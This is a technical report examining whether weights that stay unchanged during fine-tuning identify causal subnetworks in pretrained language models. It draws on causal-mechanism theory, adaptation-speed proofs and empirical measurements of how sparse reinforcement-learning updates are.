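# Whether weights that stay stable under fine-tuning reveal causal subnetworks in pretrained models

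## Pretraining, fine-tuning and two meanings of "causal"

Developers usually train a large neural network on a broad body of data, then train it further, generally more briefly, for a narrower purpose. The later training changes some of the network's internal numbers, called weights, and can leave many others almost unchanged. One interpretation is that the weights that barely change hold durable knowledge, particularly of how causes produce effects, because such knowledge stays correct when the task changes. If that were right, a researcher could find a network's causal knowledge by comparing its weights before and after the later training and marking those that barely changed, without first working out what each weight does.

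### Training and further training

A weight, or parameter, is one of the adjustable numbers in the arithmetic that turns a network's input into its output. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

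The training software then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this update many times. Under this plain rule, a weight whose gradient is zero at a given step does not change at that step, however much the network depends on it.

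Pretraining is the first and longest run of such steps, on broad data. A language model learns to predict the next token in a large part of the text on the internet. The result, a base model, mostly continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

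Fine-tuning is that further training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but changes the data, so the network learns to predict good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the network writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a second network, called a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. With verifiable rewards, the scorer is a program. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the examples of checking whether a mathematical answer matches or whether software passes its tests.

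According to what Lambert calls the elicitation view, most of a finished model's ability is already in the base model, and later training draws it out. If so, it would be unsurprising for much of the network to stay the same during fine-tuning. But Lambert expects this view to hold only for light fine-tuning, and heavy fine-tuning is growing. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 processor hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model.

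Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does not. As Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) set out in *LoRA*, the method freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction beside it, so that an input $x$ yields

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin. If $W_0$ is 12,288 by 12,288, it has about 151 million weights, while a rank-4 correction has about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained network. LoRA freezes the original weights, so their stability is no evidence about their content. If the correction is later merged into a single matrix, $W_0 + BA$, nearly every entry may differ a little from its pretrained value.

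### Picking out a part of a network and testing it

A subnetwork is a chosen subset of a network's weights or components. It is usually written as a mask, a list with a one for each weight inside the subset and a zero for each weight outside. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compare a model before and after reinforcement learning and put a one wherever the weight changed. The candidate for stored causal knowledge is therefore the complement of their subnetwork, the weights that did not change. *Break It Down* (2023) starts from a function instead. Its method holds a trained network's weights fixed and learns a mask over them, searching for the smallest subnetwork that carries out one particular subroutine of a task. A mask learned this way comes with a claim about what the subnetwork does, which a mask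 of unchanged weights lacks.

To find out what a part of a network does, researchers intervene on it. Most of these experiments change activations, the intermediate values a network computes for one input, rather than weights, which stay the same across inputs. In ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a part and see what behaviour is lost. The simplest version sets activations to zero. Mean ablation replaces them with their average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Researchers can also ablate weights by setting them to zero.

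Ablating the activations for "The Colosseum is in" may destroy information about the landmark along with the information that the sentence is English and concerns a place. Activation patching instead changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the activations at one chosen point in the model with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that point carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats the swap at other points.

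Patching activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while patching normal activations into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results, for example when either of two components can do a job alone. Disrupting one then changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, although restoring either would bring the behaviour back. Real models contain such backups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan and Arbour, 2026) shows that the effect patching measures for one component includes interactions with the state of the others. As a result, in a well-studied part of GPT-2, some components look more important than they are and others do not show up at all.

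A circuit is a subnetwork of connected components that tests like these have identified as carrying out a particular behaviour. It need not be the smallest subnetwork that could do so. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) test a candidate circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement. Their components are interpretable directions in the activations, not single weights.

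### Causes in the world that produced the data

So far "cause" has meant something inside a network. The theory of causation deals first of all with the world, and its standard tool is the structural causal model. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, define one as a set of variables, each of which gets its value from an assignment

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

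where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents") and $U_i$ for chance influences from outside the model. Take a seaside town. Sunshine $S$ depends on the weather, the number of people in shorts $H$ depends on sunshine, and so do ice-cream sales $I$. The probability of any combination of the three then splits into

$$p(S, H, I) = p(S)\, p(H \mid S)\, p(I \mid S)$$

Each factor is a causal mechanism, the process that sets one variable given its direct causes. Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a change of setting usually alters only a few of these mechanisms. The hope that weights that stay stable under fine-tuning reveal causal subnetworks comes from this hypothesis.

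Shorts and ice cream sales rise and fall together because sunshine drives both. An intervention can distinguish this correlation from causation by replacing one variable's assignment and leaving the others unchanged. If the council hands out free shorts on a cold morning, it sets the shorts variable $H$ directly, written $\mathrm{do}(H = h)$, and ice cream sales stay the same, whereas they rise if the sun comes out. Nobody could have predicted this from counts of shorts and ice creams alone. As Schölkopf and colleagues point out, without further assumptions, a correlation between two variables is equally consistent with either one causing the other or something else causing both.

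A shortcut is a correlation that helps a network predict its target in the training data but is not causal and can fail elsewhere, such as using the number of people in shorts to predict ice-cream sales. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by this failure alone, as decision rules that work on data like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. One example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and guessed from how common pneumonia was there. Testing it on more scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the shortcut.

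### The two meanings

A weight can be causal in two senses. It is causally relevant to a behaviour if intervening on the weight changes the behaviour. It can also encode the causal structure of the data, in that its value reflects which variables in the world cause which others, and by what mechanism. The two senses are easy to confuse, partly because the notation is the same. Marks and colleagues write a patched activation with the same $\mathrm{do}$ operator that denotes an intervention in the world, such as handing out shorts.

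*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) separates questions about a model from questions about the world it models, and argues that the model's causal structure has no a priori connection to the world's. Its example is a model that predicts strokes from age, profession, exercise and body-mass index, with exactly correct probabilities. Measuring how much each input raises or lowers the prediction still would not show how to avoid a stroke, because changing one of these factors in a person's life may change the others, and an input may affect the prediction only because it correlates with strokes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat claims about circuits as claims about the model, specifically about influence within the network. Recovering the variables that generated the data belongs to a separate field,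 causal representation learning, and requires its own assumptions.

Either property can hold without the other, and a network with four weights is enough to show it. Let it predict ice-cream sales from shorts and sunshine:

$$\hat{I} = v_1 w_1 H + v_2 w_2 S$$

Suppose that sales are always $2S$, that $H$ happens to equal $S$ every day in the training data (in suitable units), and that training ends with $w_1 = 2$, $v_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ and $v_2 = 0$. Every prediction on the training data is then correct. Setting $w_1$ to zero makes all predictions zero, so $w_1$ is causally relevant. But it carries a shortcut, because handing out shorts in January would raise the predicted sales without changing the real ones. The weight $w_2$ equals the true causal effect of sunshine on sales, but deleting it changes no predictions, because $v_2$ multiplies its contribution by zero.

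*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) says that a network contains a model of some aspect of the world if a simple function can read that aspect off its activations. On this definition, a number can encode something even if nothing else in the network uses it, though one might object to calling that encoding. Testing whether the output depends on the number requires an intervention. Joshi and colleagues note that a simple classifier can read a concept from a model's activations with high accuracy even when pushing the activations in the direction the classifier uses does not reliably change the model's behaviour. The definition also sets a low bar for the purposes of this report, because the network only has to represent the state of the world (how sunny it is), not what that state causes.

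Shortcuts that influence a model's output are just as easy to produce. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. After they ablated the components that a human judged irrelevant to the task, the output matched gender 54.0% of the time and profession 88.5%. The ablated components had therefore been driving the output, although the gender information they carried did not cause anyone to be a nurse.

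The inference from still weights to causal knowledge can now be set out as a chain:

1. The weight did not move during fine-tuning.
2. It did not move because what it encodes still holds in the new setting.
3. What still holds is causal structure.

Each step in this inference can fail separately. The weight may have changed by too little for the measure to detect. It may have stayed stable for reasons unrelated to what it encodes. Or it may encode a shortcut that still holds. Even if every step were sound, they would establish only that the weight encodes causal structure, as $w_2$ does. Determining whether the network's behaviour depends on that weight requires an intervention.

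## Why an unchanged cause might leave weights unchanged

The strongest form of the proposal assumes that many separate causal mechanisms produced the network's training data, and that a new task changes only a few of them. If pretraining was long and varied enough, the network has a good model of each mechanism and stores it in its own small set of weights. Fine-tuning then has nothing to correct in the sets whose mechanisms still hold, so only the other weights move. Comparing the network before and after fine-tuning therefore separates the weights for changed mechanisms from the weights for unchanged ones. Repeating the comparison over many tasks would identify a sparse core of weights that never moved, which would encode the mechanisms that all the tasks share.

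Some parts of this argument have much stronger support than others. The theory of causation offers only a hypothesis that mechanisms change a few at a time. A theorem supports the claim that fine-tuning leaves the other weights unchanged, but it covers only models with a separate block of parameters for each mechanism. Whether an ordinary pretrained network resembles such a model is mostly guesswork.

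### Mechanisms that change one at a time

The split of $p(S, H, I)$ for the seaside town is an example of a causal factorisation, which is only one of many ways to factorise a joint probability. In general it reads:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate what is special about the causal factorisation with the altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$ of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature, so the causal factorisation is $p(A)\,p(T \mid A)$. The two countries have stations at different heights, which changes $p(A)$, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so $p(T \mid A)$ should hardly change. The alternative, $p(T)\,p(A \mid T)$, is just as accurate within either country, but both of its factors change from one country to the other.

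The example rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which is that the process generating the data consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Changing one mechanism does not change the others, so moving every Austrian station to a mountain top would not alter how temperature falls with height. Knowing one mechanism also does not help in working out another, so a list of station altitudes is no help in finding how many degrees the air loses per hundred metres.

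Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from the first part. They state it only for small changes in a distribution, and it applies only to the causal factorisation. In any other factorisation, changing one physical mechanism may alter many or all of the terms. They trace the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one equation in a causal system leaves the others as they were, and to Herbert Simon's criterion that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention.

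Whether a change is sparse also depends on the variables used to describe it. In another of their examples, a finger moves and a cube falls. Only the positions of the finger and cube change, but many pixels in the picture change as a result. A neural network receives pixels or tokens, so it can benefit from sparse shifts only if it first computes variables like these positions from its input.

How often real shifts are sparse is an open question. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) assumes sparse shifts to infer causal graphs, but calls the assumption a hypothesis and "not a fact", and acknowledges that sparsity is hard to verify. In its account, sparsity depends on how detailed the causal model is. No mechanism ever shifts at the level of microscopic physics, all mechanisms shift in a crude model that omits many causes, and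 sparse shifts fall somewhere in between. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which presents a method for social survey data, still assumes sparsity through a prior that favours small probabilities of a shift in each mechanism.

### Why the gradient is zero

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, connected sparse shifts to the training of parameters. Their model has a separate block of parameters $\theta_i$ for each variable, used only to predict that variable from its parents. The model trains on one distribution, $P_1$, and then adapts to a second, $P_2$, by gradient steps. They proved that the expected gradient on a block is zero if the block has the correct causal parents, it learned its mechanism perfectly from $P_1$, and that mechanism is the same in $P_2$.

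The proof is short. The log-likelihood of an example is a sum with one term per block, and $\theta_i$ appears only in its own term, so the others drop out of its gradient. This leaves

$$\sum_{\mathrm{pa}_i} P_2(\mathrm{pa}_i) \sum_{v} P_2(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log P_{\theta_i}(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where $v$ runs over the values of the variable. Because the mechanism did not change, $P_2(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$ equals $P_1(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$, and because training was perfect, that equals the model's own $P_{\theta_i}(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$. A probability times the derivative of its logarithm is simply the derivative of the probability, so the inner sum becomes

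$$\sum_{v} \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} P_{\theta_i}(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \sum_{v} P_{\theta_i}(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\, 1 = 0$$

This holds for any $P_2(\mathrm{pa}_i)$. Even if the causes become far more or less common than before, a block that correctly predicts the effect from them needs no update.

The gradient is zero only on average. Each example still moves the parameters slightly towards its own outcome, and these changes cancel only over many examples, so the weights fluctuate even in the ideal case. The theorem also shows only that an unchanged mechanism implies a zero gradient, while inferring causes from stable weights requires the converse. That inference is risky because the gradient depends on the factor $P_2(\mathrm{pa}_i)$. If some value of the causes never occurs in the new data, this factor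 is zero and the parameters specific to that value get no gradient, whether their mechanism changed, stayed the same or was wrong from the start.

Bengio and colleagues use rain and umbrellas to explain why the direction of the model matters. Suppose a model of a rainy town moves to a dry one where people respond to rain in the same way. With some invented numbers:

| Quantity | Rainy town | Dry town |
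|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Umbrella, given rain | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of an umbrella | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Rain, given an umbrella | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Rain, given no umbrella | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The first three rows are the parameters of the causal model, and only one of them changes. The last three are the parameters of a model that treats umbrellas as the cause of rain. This model describes each town as well as the causal model does, but the move changes all three of its parameters.

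The difference in how many parameters the two models must relearn grows with the number of values each variable can take. Let $A$ cause $B$, and let each take 10 values. A distribution over 10 values has 9 free parameters, because the probabilities must sum to one. The causal model therefore has 9 parameters for $P(A)$ and $10 \times 9 = 90$ for $P(B \mid A)$, or 99 in total. The reverse model also has 99, with 9 for $P(B)$ and 90 for $P(A \mid B)$. If an intervention changes $P(A)$, the causal model must relearn 9 parameters and the reverse model all 99. If it changes $P(B \mid A)$, the causal model must relearn up to 90, and its advantage nearly disappears.

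Bengio and colleagues trained both models on data from a system in which $A$ causes $B$, changed $P(A)$, and let the models adapt to one new example at a time. They repeated this for 100 training distributions with 100 changes each. The causal model adapted faster. Its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then shrank to zero, because either model can represent any joint distribution of $A$ and $B$.

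They then used this speed to find out which variable was the cause. A single adjustable number, starting at 0.5, represented the learner's belief that $A$ causes $B$. In each episode, both models adapted to a small sample from a newly changed distribution, and the belief moved towards the model that predicted the sample better while adapting. It reached 1 within 500 episodes, whether each variable had 10 possible values or 100. When small neural networks replaced the probability tables, 50 to 100 episodes were enough to recover the causal graph. In the last experiment, the learner was given only two mixtures of $A$ and $B$, produced by a rotation, and it learned an angle that undid the mixing. This is a first step towards finding causal variables in raw data, though the learner had to find only one unknown number, and a picture would involve thousands.

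These results support the theory, but the method compares how fast two candidate models learn. It does not look for parameters that stayed unchanged in a single trained model. In all the experiments on cause and effect, the intervention was on the cause.

### When the causal model adapts more slowly

An intervention on the effect can reverse the result. Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, began with a gap in the counting argument: the standard guarantees for gradient descent do not usually depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to travel. For the probability tables above, after $T$ examples,

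$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_{\bar\theta})\right] \le \frac{\delta / c + c B^2}{2\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \delta = \lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^* \rVert^2$$

The left side measures how badly the adapted model still fits the new distribution $p^*$. On the right, $c$ sets the step size and $B$ limits the size of a single gradient. Both are the same for the two models, so the difference comes from $\delta$, the squared distance between the old parameters and the nearest ones that fit the new data.

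After an intervention on the cause, the theory matches intuition. With $K$ values per variable, the reverse model starts at least $K$ times as far away as the causal one, by this squared measure. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule shifts each of the $K$ distributions $P(A \mid B = b)$ by exactly as much as $P(A)$ shifted, so the reverse model has to make the same change $K$ times.

They intervene on the effect by drawing $B$ from a new distribution, regardless of $A$, as if a lottery decided who carries an umbrella. The causal model must now replace every row of its table $P(B \mid A)$ with the same new row. The reverse model must learn a new $P(B)$ and also learn that umbrellas no longer predict rain. The causal model starts closer to its target than the reverse model does only if the new distribution of $B$ lies within a certain radius of a point determined by the old system. In simulations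 with 20 values per variable and mechanisms drawn uniformly at random, the new distribution usually fell outside that radius, and the reverse model adapted faster.

The causal model's advantage after interventions on the cause was larger than its disadvantage after interventions on the effect, so an average over five of each still favoured it. But when Le Priol and colleagues drew mechanisms that concentrate their probability on a few values, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause and none after interventions on the effect, and the average no longer distinguished the two models. For continuous variables with normal distributions, the models performed equally well after interventions on the effect. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023), which later applied the same distance measure, reports a tie in one scenario and an initial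 advantage for the causal model in the others, so the causal model's disadvantage does not appear in every setting.

In one of their special cases, $A$ and $B$ are independent, and the intervention changes the distribution of $B$ but leaves them independent. With 10 values each, the causal model must change the 90 free parameters of $P(B \mid A)$ and can keep the 9 of $P(A)$. The reverse model changes only the 9 parameters of $P(B)$ and keeps the 90 of $P(A \mid B)$. Picking the model with more unchanged parameters as the causal one would therefore give the wrong answer. Approximately the same thing should happen when $A$ influences $B$ weakly, because the reverse model's 90 parameters would then change by amounts that a tolerance for small changes would ignore. The problem should therefore not be limited to cases where $A$ has no influence on $B$ and there is arguably no causal knowledge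 to find.

In the other case, the intervention changes a single row of $P(B \mid A)$, so people respond differently to only one kind of weather. This is the sparsest possible shift. The causal model has $K$ parameters to change and the reverse model has $K^2 + K$, but most of the reverse model's parameters change only slightly. The two models' distances are therefore on the same scale, and in simulation the causal model had no significant advantage.

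Bengio and colleagues' theorem still holds. After an intervention on the effect, the causal model's block for $P(A)$ has an expected gradient of zero. But the speed of adaptation is an unreliable guide to causal structure, even though changes to the effect can carry information about causal direction. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, given some further assumptions, data from many environments can reveal which of two variables is the cause if either the cause's distribution or the mechanism behind the effect varies while the other stays fixed.

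Results are more favorable to causal models when there are more than two variables. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, generated artificial data from causal graphs of 10 or 20 variables and trained one small neural network per variable. Each network in the causal models received only the direct causes of its variable as input, while otherwise identical models used all the remaining variables. After an intervention on a single variable, the causal models adapted fastest and most reliably, and the benefits were clearest when data were scarce and the graph had few arrows.

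This is about as close as the literature comes to testing the idea in neural networks, but the setup still differs substantially from a pretrained language model. The researchers supplied the variables, and even the models they call monolithic consisted of separate networks, so no weight served two variables. In ordinary deep networks, Scherrer and colleagues expect widespread rather than sparse change. The components adapt to one another during training, so most of them are likely to change when the distribution does.

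### From separate blocks to shared weights

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, processes every token with the same matrices, whatever the text is about, and has no separate block for rain or umbrellas. Its loss is a sum of terms, one for each token given the tokens before it, but word order need not follow causal order. For example, "The streets are wet because it rained" puts the effect first. A language model therefore seems to learn one of the non-causal factorisations, in which a single changed mechanism can disturb many terms. It might still represent causes and their effects internally, but the theorem does not show that it does, or that it would keep them in separate weights.

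The result fails if two predictions share even one weight. Suppose a network uses sunshine $S$ to predict ice-cream sales as $u w S$ and the number of people in shorts as $v w S$, so both predictions depend on $w$. Say that sales are $2S$ and shorts are $S$, and that training ended with $w = 1$, $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, which makes both predictions exact. Then a second kiosk opens and sales rise to $3S$. The effect of sunshine on shorts does not change, and changing $u$ from 2 to 3 would make both predictions exact again.

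Gradient descent instead changes all three weights, including $v$, which belongs only to the mechanism that stayed the same. With half the squared error as the loss and $S = 1$, the gradient starts at $-2$ for $w$, $-1$ for $u$ and 0 for $v$, so the shared weight $w$ initially moves fastest. Once $w$ has moved, the prediction for shorts is also wrong, and $v$ has to change to compensate. With very small steps, training ends near $w = 1.32$, $u = 2.27$ and $v = 0.76$.

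*Fine-tuning with sparse updates* (Liu, January 2026) reports similar behavior in a larger toy network. Liu built a three-layer network whose first and third layers were identical to those of the network that generated the data, so only the middle layer was wrong. Ordinary training moved the middle layer less than the two correct ones. When Liu added a penalty on the total change in the weights, the correct layers ended almost where they had started, and only the middle layer had clearly moved. The information about which layer needed to change was therefore available, but ordinary training did not reveal it.

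Training would have to meet at least three conditions for Bengio and colleagues' result to carry over to a pretrained network. The first is modularity, meaning that each mechanism has its own weights, or nearly so. The pretraining loss does not directly favor this, because a network can predict just as well with its functions mixed together as with them separated. The evidence that modularity arises anyway is mixed. *Break It Down* looked for subnetworks that carry out single subroutines and found them more reliably in pretrained language models than in models trained from scratch, but saw no such benefit for vision. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares ordinary dense transformers with sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. At the same pretraining loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits for the tasks tested. Dense networks therefore have some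 separation, but less than the architecture could achieve at the same loss. The modules in both papers are steps in a computation, such as tracking how deeply a list is nested, and nobody has shown that such steps correspond to mechanisms in the world.

The second condition is a converged solution. The proof assumes that the model has learned each mechanism perfectly, including on the inputs found in the new data. If pretraining covered a mechanism only thinly, the model will keep improving on it during fine-tuning, so its weights will move even though the mechanism itself hasn't changed. Shared weights make the condition harder to meet. Even at a minimum of the pretraining loss, the gradient on a shared weight may be zero only because the gradients from different kinds of text cancel out. Fine-tuning on one kind of text removes some of those gradients, so the rest no longer cancel and the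 weight moves.

The third is a small shift. Sparse mechanism shift concerns small changes in distribution, and going from web pages to conversations with an assistant may not be a small one. The objective also has to stay the same. Supervised fine-tuning meets this requirement because it keeps the pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a reward, and a model that maximized the likelihood need not maximize the reward. The zero-gradient proof then doesn't apply, however well the model understands the world.

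The idea of a small shift could be broadened to include tasks that reuse an old mechanism with new inputs, which Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025) consider in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*. In their simplest example, a digit $Y$ is $X_1 - X_2$ in the first setting and $X_3 - X_2$ in the second, modulo 10 and apart from some noise. The subtraction stays the same, even though no conditional distribution of $Y$ given any of the other variables does. They show that a learner can adapt from few examples when a small number of mechanisms it has already learned combine to solve the new task, and that adaptation is slow when none of them fits.

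A network that had learned to subtract might therefore keep the weights that do the subtraction and change only those that select the inputs. The stable weights could then contain reusable parts, but they would be less useful for finding causal structure, because the weights that changed would encode which variables cause $Y$.

### Where the proposal comes from

No published paper or post seems to make the whole argument for pretrained networks. Its parts come from work with other aims. Bengio and colleagues proposed adaptation speed as a training signal for models they had divided into blocks themselves. Schölkopf and colleagues imagine modules that engineers could fine-tune individually, but as a feature of architectures still to be built. They also discuss pretraining on huge datasets and ask why one could not just train a very large model on everything. Part of their answer is that machine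 learning needs more modular architectures, which suggests they did not think ordinary pretraining already stored mechanisms separately.

Research on fine-tuning has found sparse gradients and updates, but it doesn't interpret them causally. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2023) found that a small share of a pretrained model's parameters accounts for most of the gradient's size. This resembles the sparse gradients in the theorem, but the paper attributes it to how pretraining reshapes the loss around the starting point. Mukherjee and colleagues also find sparse changes, but their main conjecture is about training only the weights that changed. Liu comes closer to a causal interpretation by suggesting sparse updates as an interpretability tool, with the unchanged layers showing what two datasets have in common, but that can include shortcuts as well as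 causes.

In the most closely related paper, *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the directions in weight matrices that fine-tuning leaves unchanged are irrelevant to the new task or already suited to it. They split each matrix into singular vectors, the directions the layer responds to, and singular values, the strength of each response. The leading directions, those with the largest values, barely turned during fine-tuning in either language or vision models. When Yu and colleagues put the original directions back into a fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, it lost almost no performance. Random directions in their place did serious damage, so the model was using the stable directions.

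However, these stable directions are not the sparse set of stable weights that the proposal describes. Each direction spans a whole matrix, so strengthening one slightly can change nearly every individual weight while the direction itself stays fixed. Yu and colleagues also found that the main predictor of stability was how small the update was relative to the pretrained matrix. They conclude that the stable directions hold structure that transfers between tasks, but they do not conclude that this structure is causal. Transfer alone would not show that it is, since English grammar also transfers between tasks.

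## Measuring which weights changed

Researchers identify stable weights by comparing each weight before and after fine-tuning and choosing a threshold above which a difference counts as a change. Much of the disagreement over how many weights fine-tuning changes comes from differences in this threshold and in the numerical precision of the stored weights.

### What each measure can miss

Let $w$ be a weight before fine-tuning and $w'$ the same weight afterwards. Let $W$ be a pretrained weight matrix and $\Delta W$ its update, meaning the changes that fine-tuning made to it.

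| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | $\lvert w' - w \rvert$ | A small weight that doubles |
| Relative change | $\lvert w' - w \rvert / \lvert w \rvert$ | A large weight that moves far for its effect on the output but little for its size |
| Unchanged share | Share of weights with $\lvert w' - w \rvert \le \tau$ | Widespread changes just under the tolerance $\tau$ |
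| Size of the update | $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \lVert W \rVert_F$ | Which weights moved, and to what effect |
| Rank of the update | Number of independent directions in $\Delta W$ | How strong each direction is |
| Stability of singular vectors | $\lvert u_i' \cdot u_i \rvert$, which is 1 if direction $i$ did not turn | Changes of strength along a direction |

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It does not measure whether a weight change helped or harmed the model. Altaf (2026) showed this in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The real post-training update raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to 64.5%, while a random update with the same norm in every matrix lowered it to between 4% and 6%.

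Rank has the opposite weakness, because it counts directions without weighting them by size. An update with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has 101 independent directions, but one of them accounts for half of its squared Frobenius norm. The stable rank, which divides $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2$ by the square of the largest singular value, is 2. Altaf computed both kinds of measure after supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The number of singular values above 1% of the largest was 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for pure noise, while the stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise.

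Singular vectors can turn even when almost no weight moves. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and change the upper right entry from 0 to 0.01. The leading direction turns by about 42 degrees, because the two directions were almost equally strong, yet three of the four weights are exactly what they were.

None of the six measures accounts for the input a weight multiplies. A tiny change to a weight whose input is often large can matter more than a big change to one whose input is nearly always zero.

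### Which weights reinforcement learning changed

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of ten released language models before and after reinforcement learning, covering seven algorithms. They use "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. All the weights were 16-bit numbers, and a weight counted as unchanged if it had moved by no more than $10^{-5}$.

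By this rule, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread about evenly across layers and matrices, except that the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale activations, hardly changed. Although few weights changed, the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank, so unlike a LoRA update, they were not confined to a few directions.

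One run used PRIME, an algorithm that scores the steps of a solution as well as its answer. Across the run's checkpoints, about 72% of the weights never changed, 20% changed and stayed changed, and 8% received updates that cancelled out. Someone who compared only the weights before and after training would count that 8% as stable.

The set of weights that stay stable is partly reproducible, but much of it depends on the random seed. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model with two seeds, each run changed 36.7% of the weights, and 60.5% of the weights that changed in the first run also changed in the second, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. These figures imply that about 49% of all weights stayed the same in both runs, compared with 40% expected by chance.

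They also repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. With DPO, average accuracy on five test sets was 41.9%, against 40.3% for full fine-tuning, and with PRIME it was 72.2% against 69.8%. The retrained weights matched those of the original runs in 94.0% of cases with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME, and in all cases when the tolerance was raised to $10^{-4}$. The match at the higher tolerance is weaker evidence, because a weight that had moved by less than $10^{-4}$ in the first run would match without any retraining. The experiment shows that the other weights did not need to change, but not whether the model needed them, because they remained in place and in use throughout.

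The contrast with supervised fine-tuning depended on the data. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse when the training data resemble what the model already produces. Penalizing the model for drifting made little difference. With the penalty, 69.8% of weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without it.

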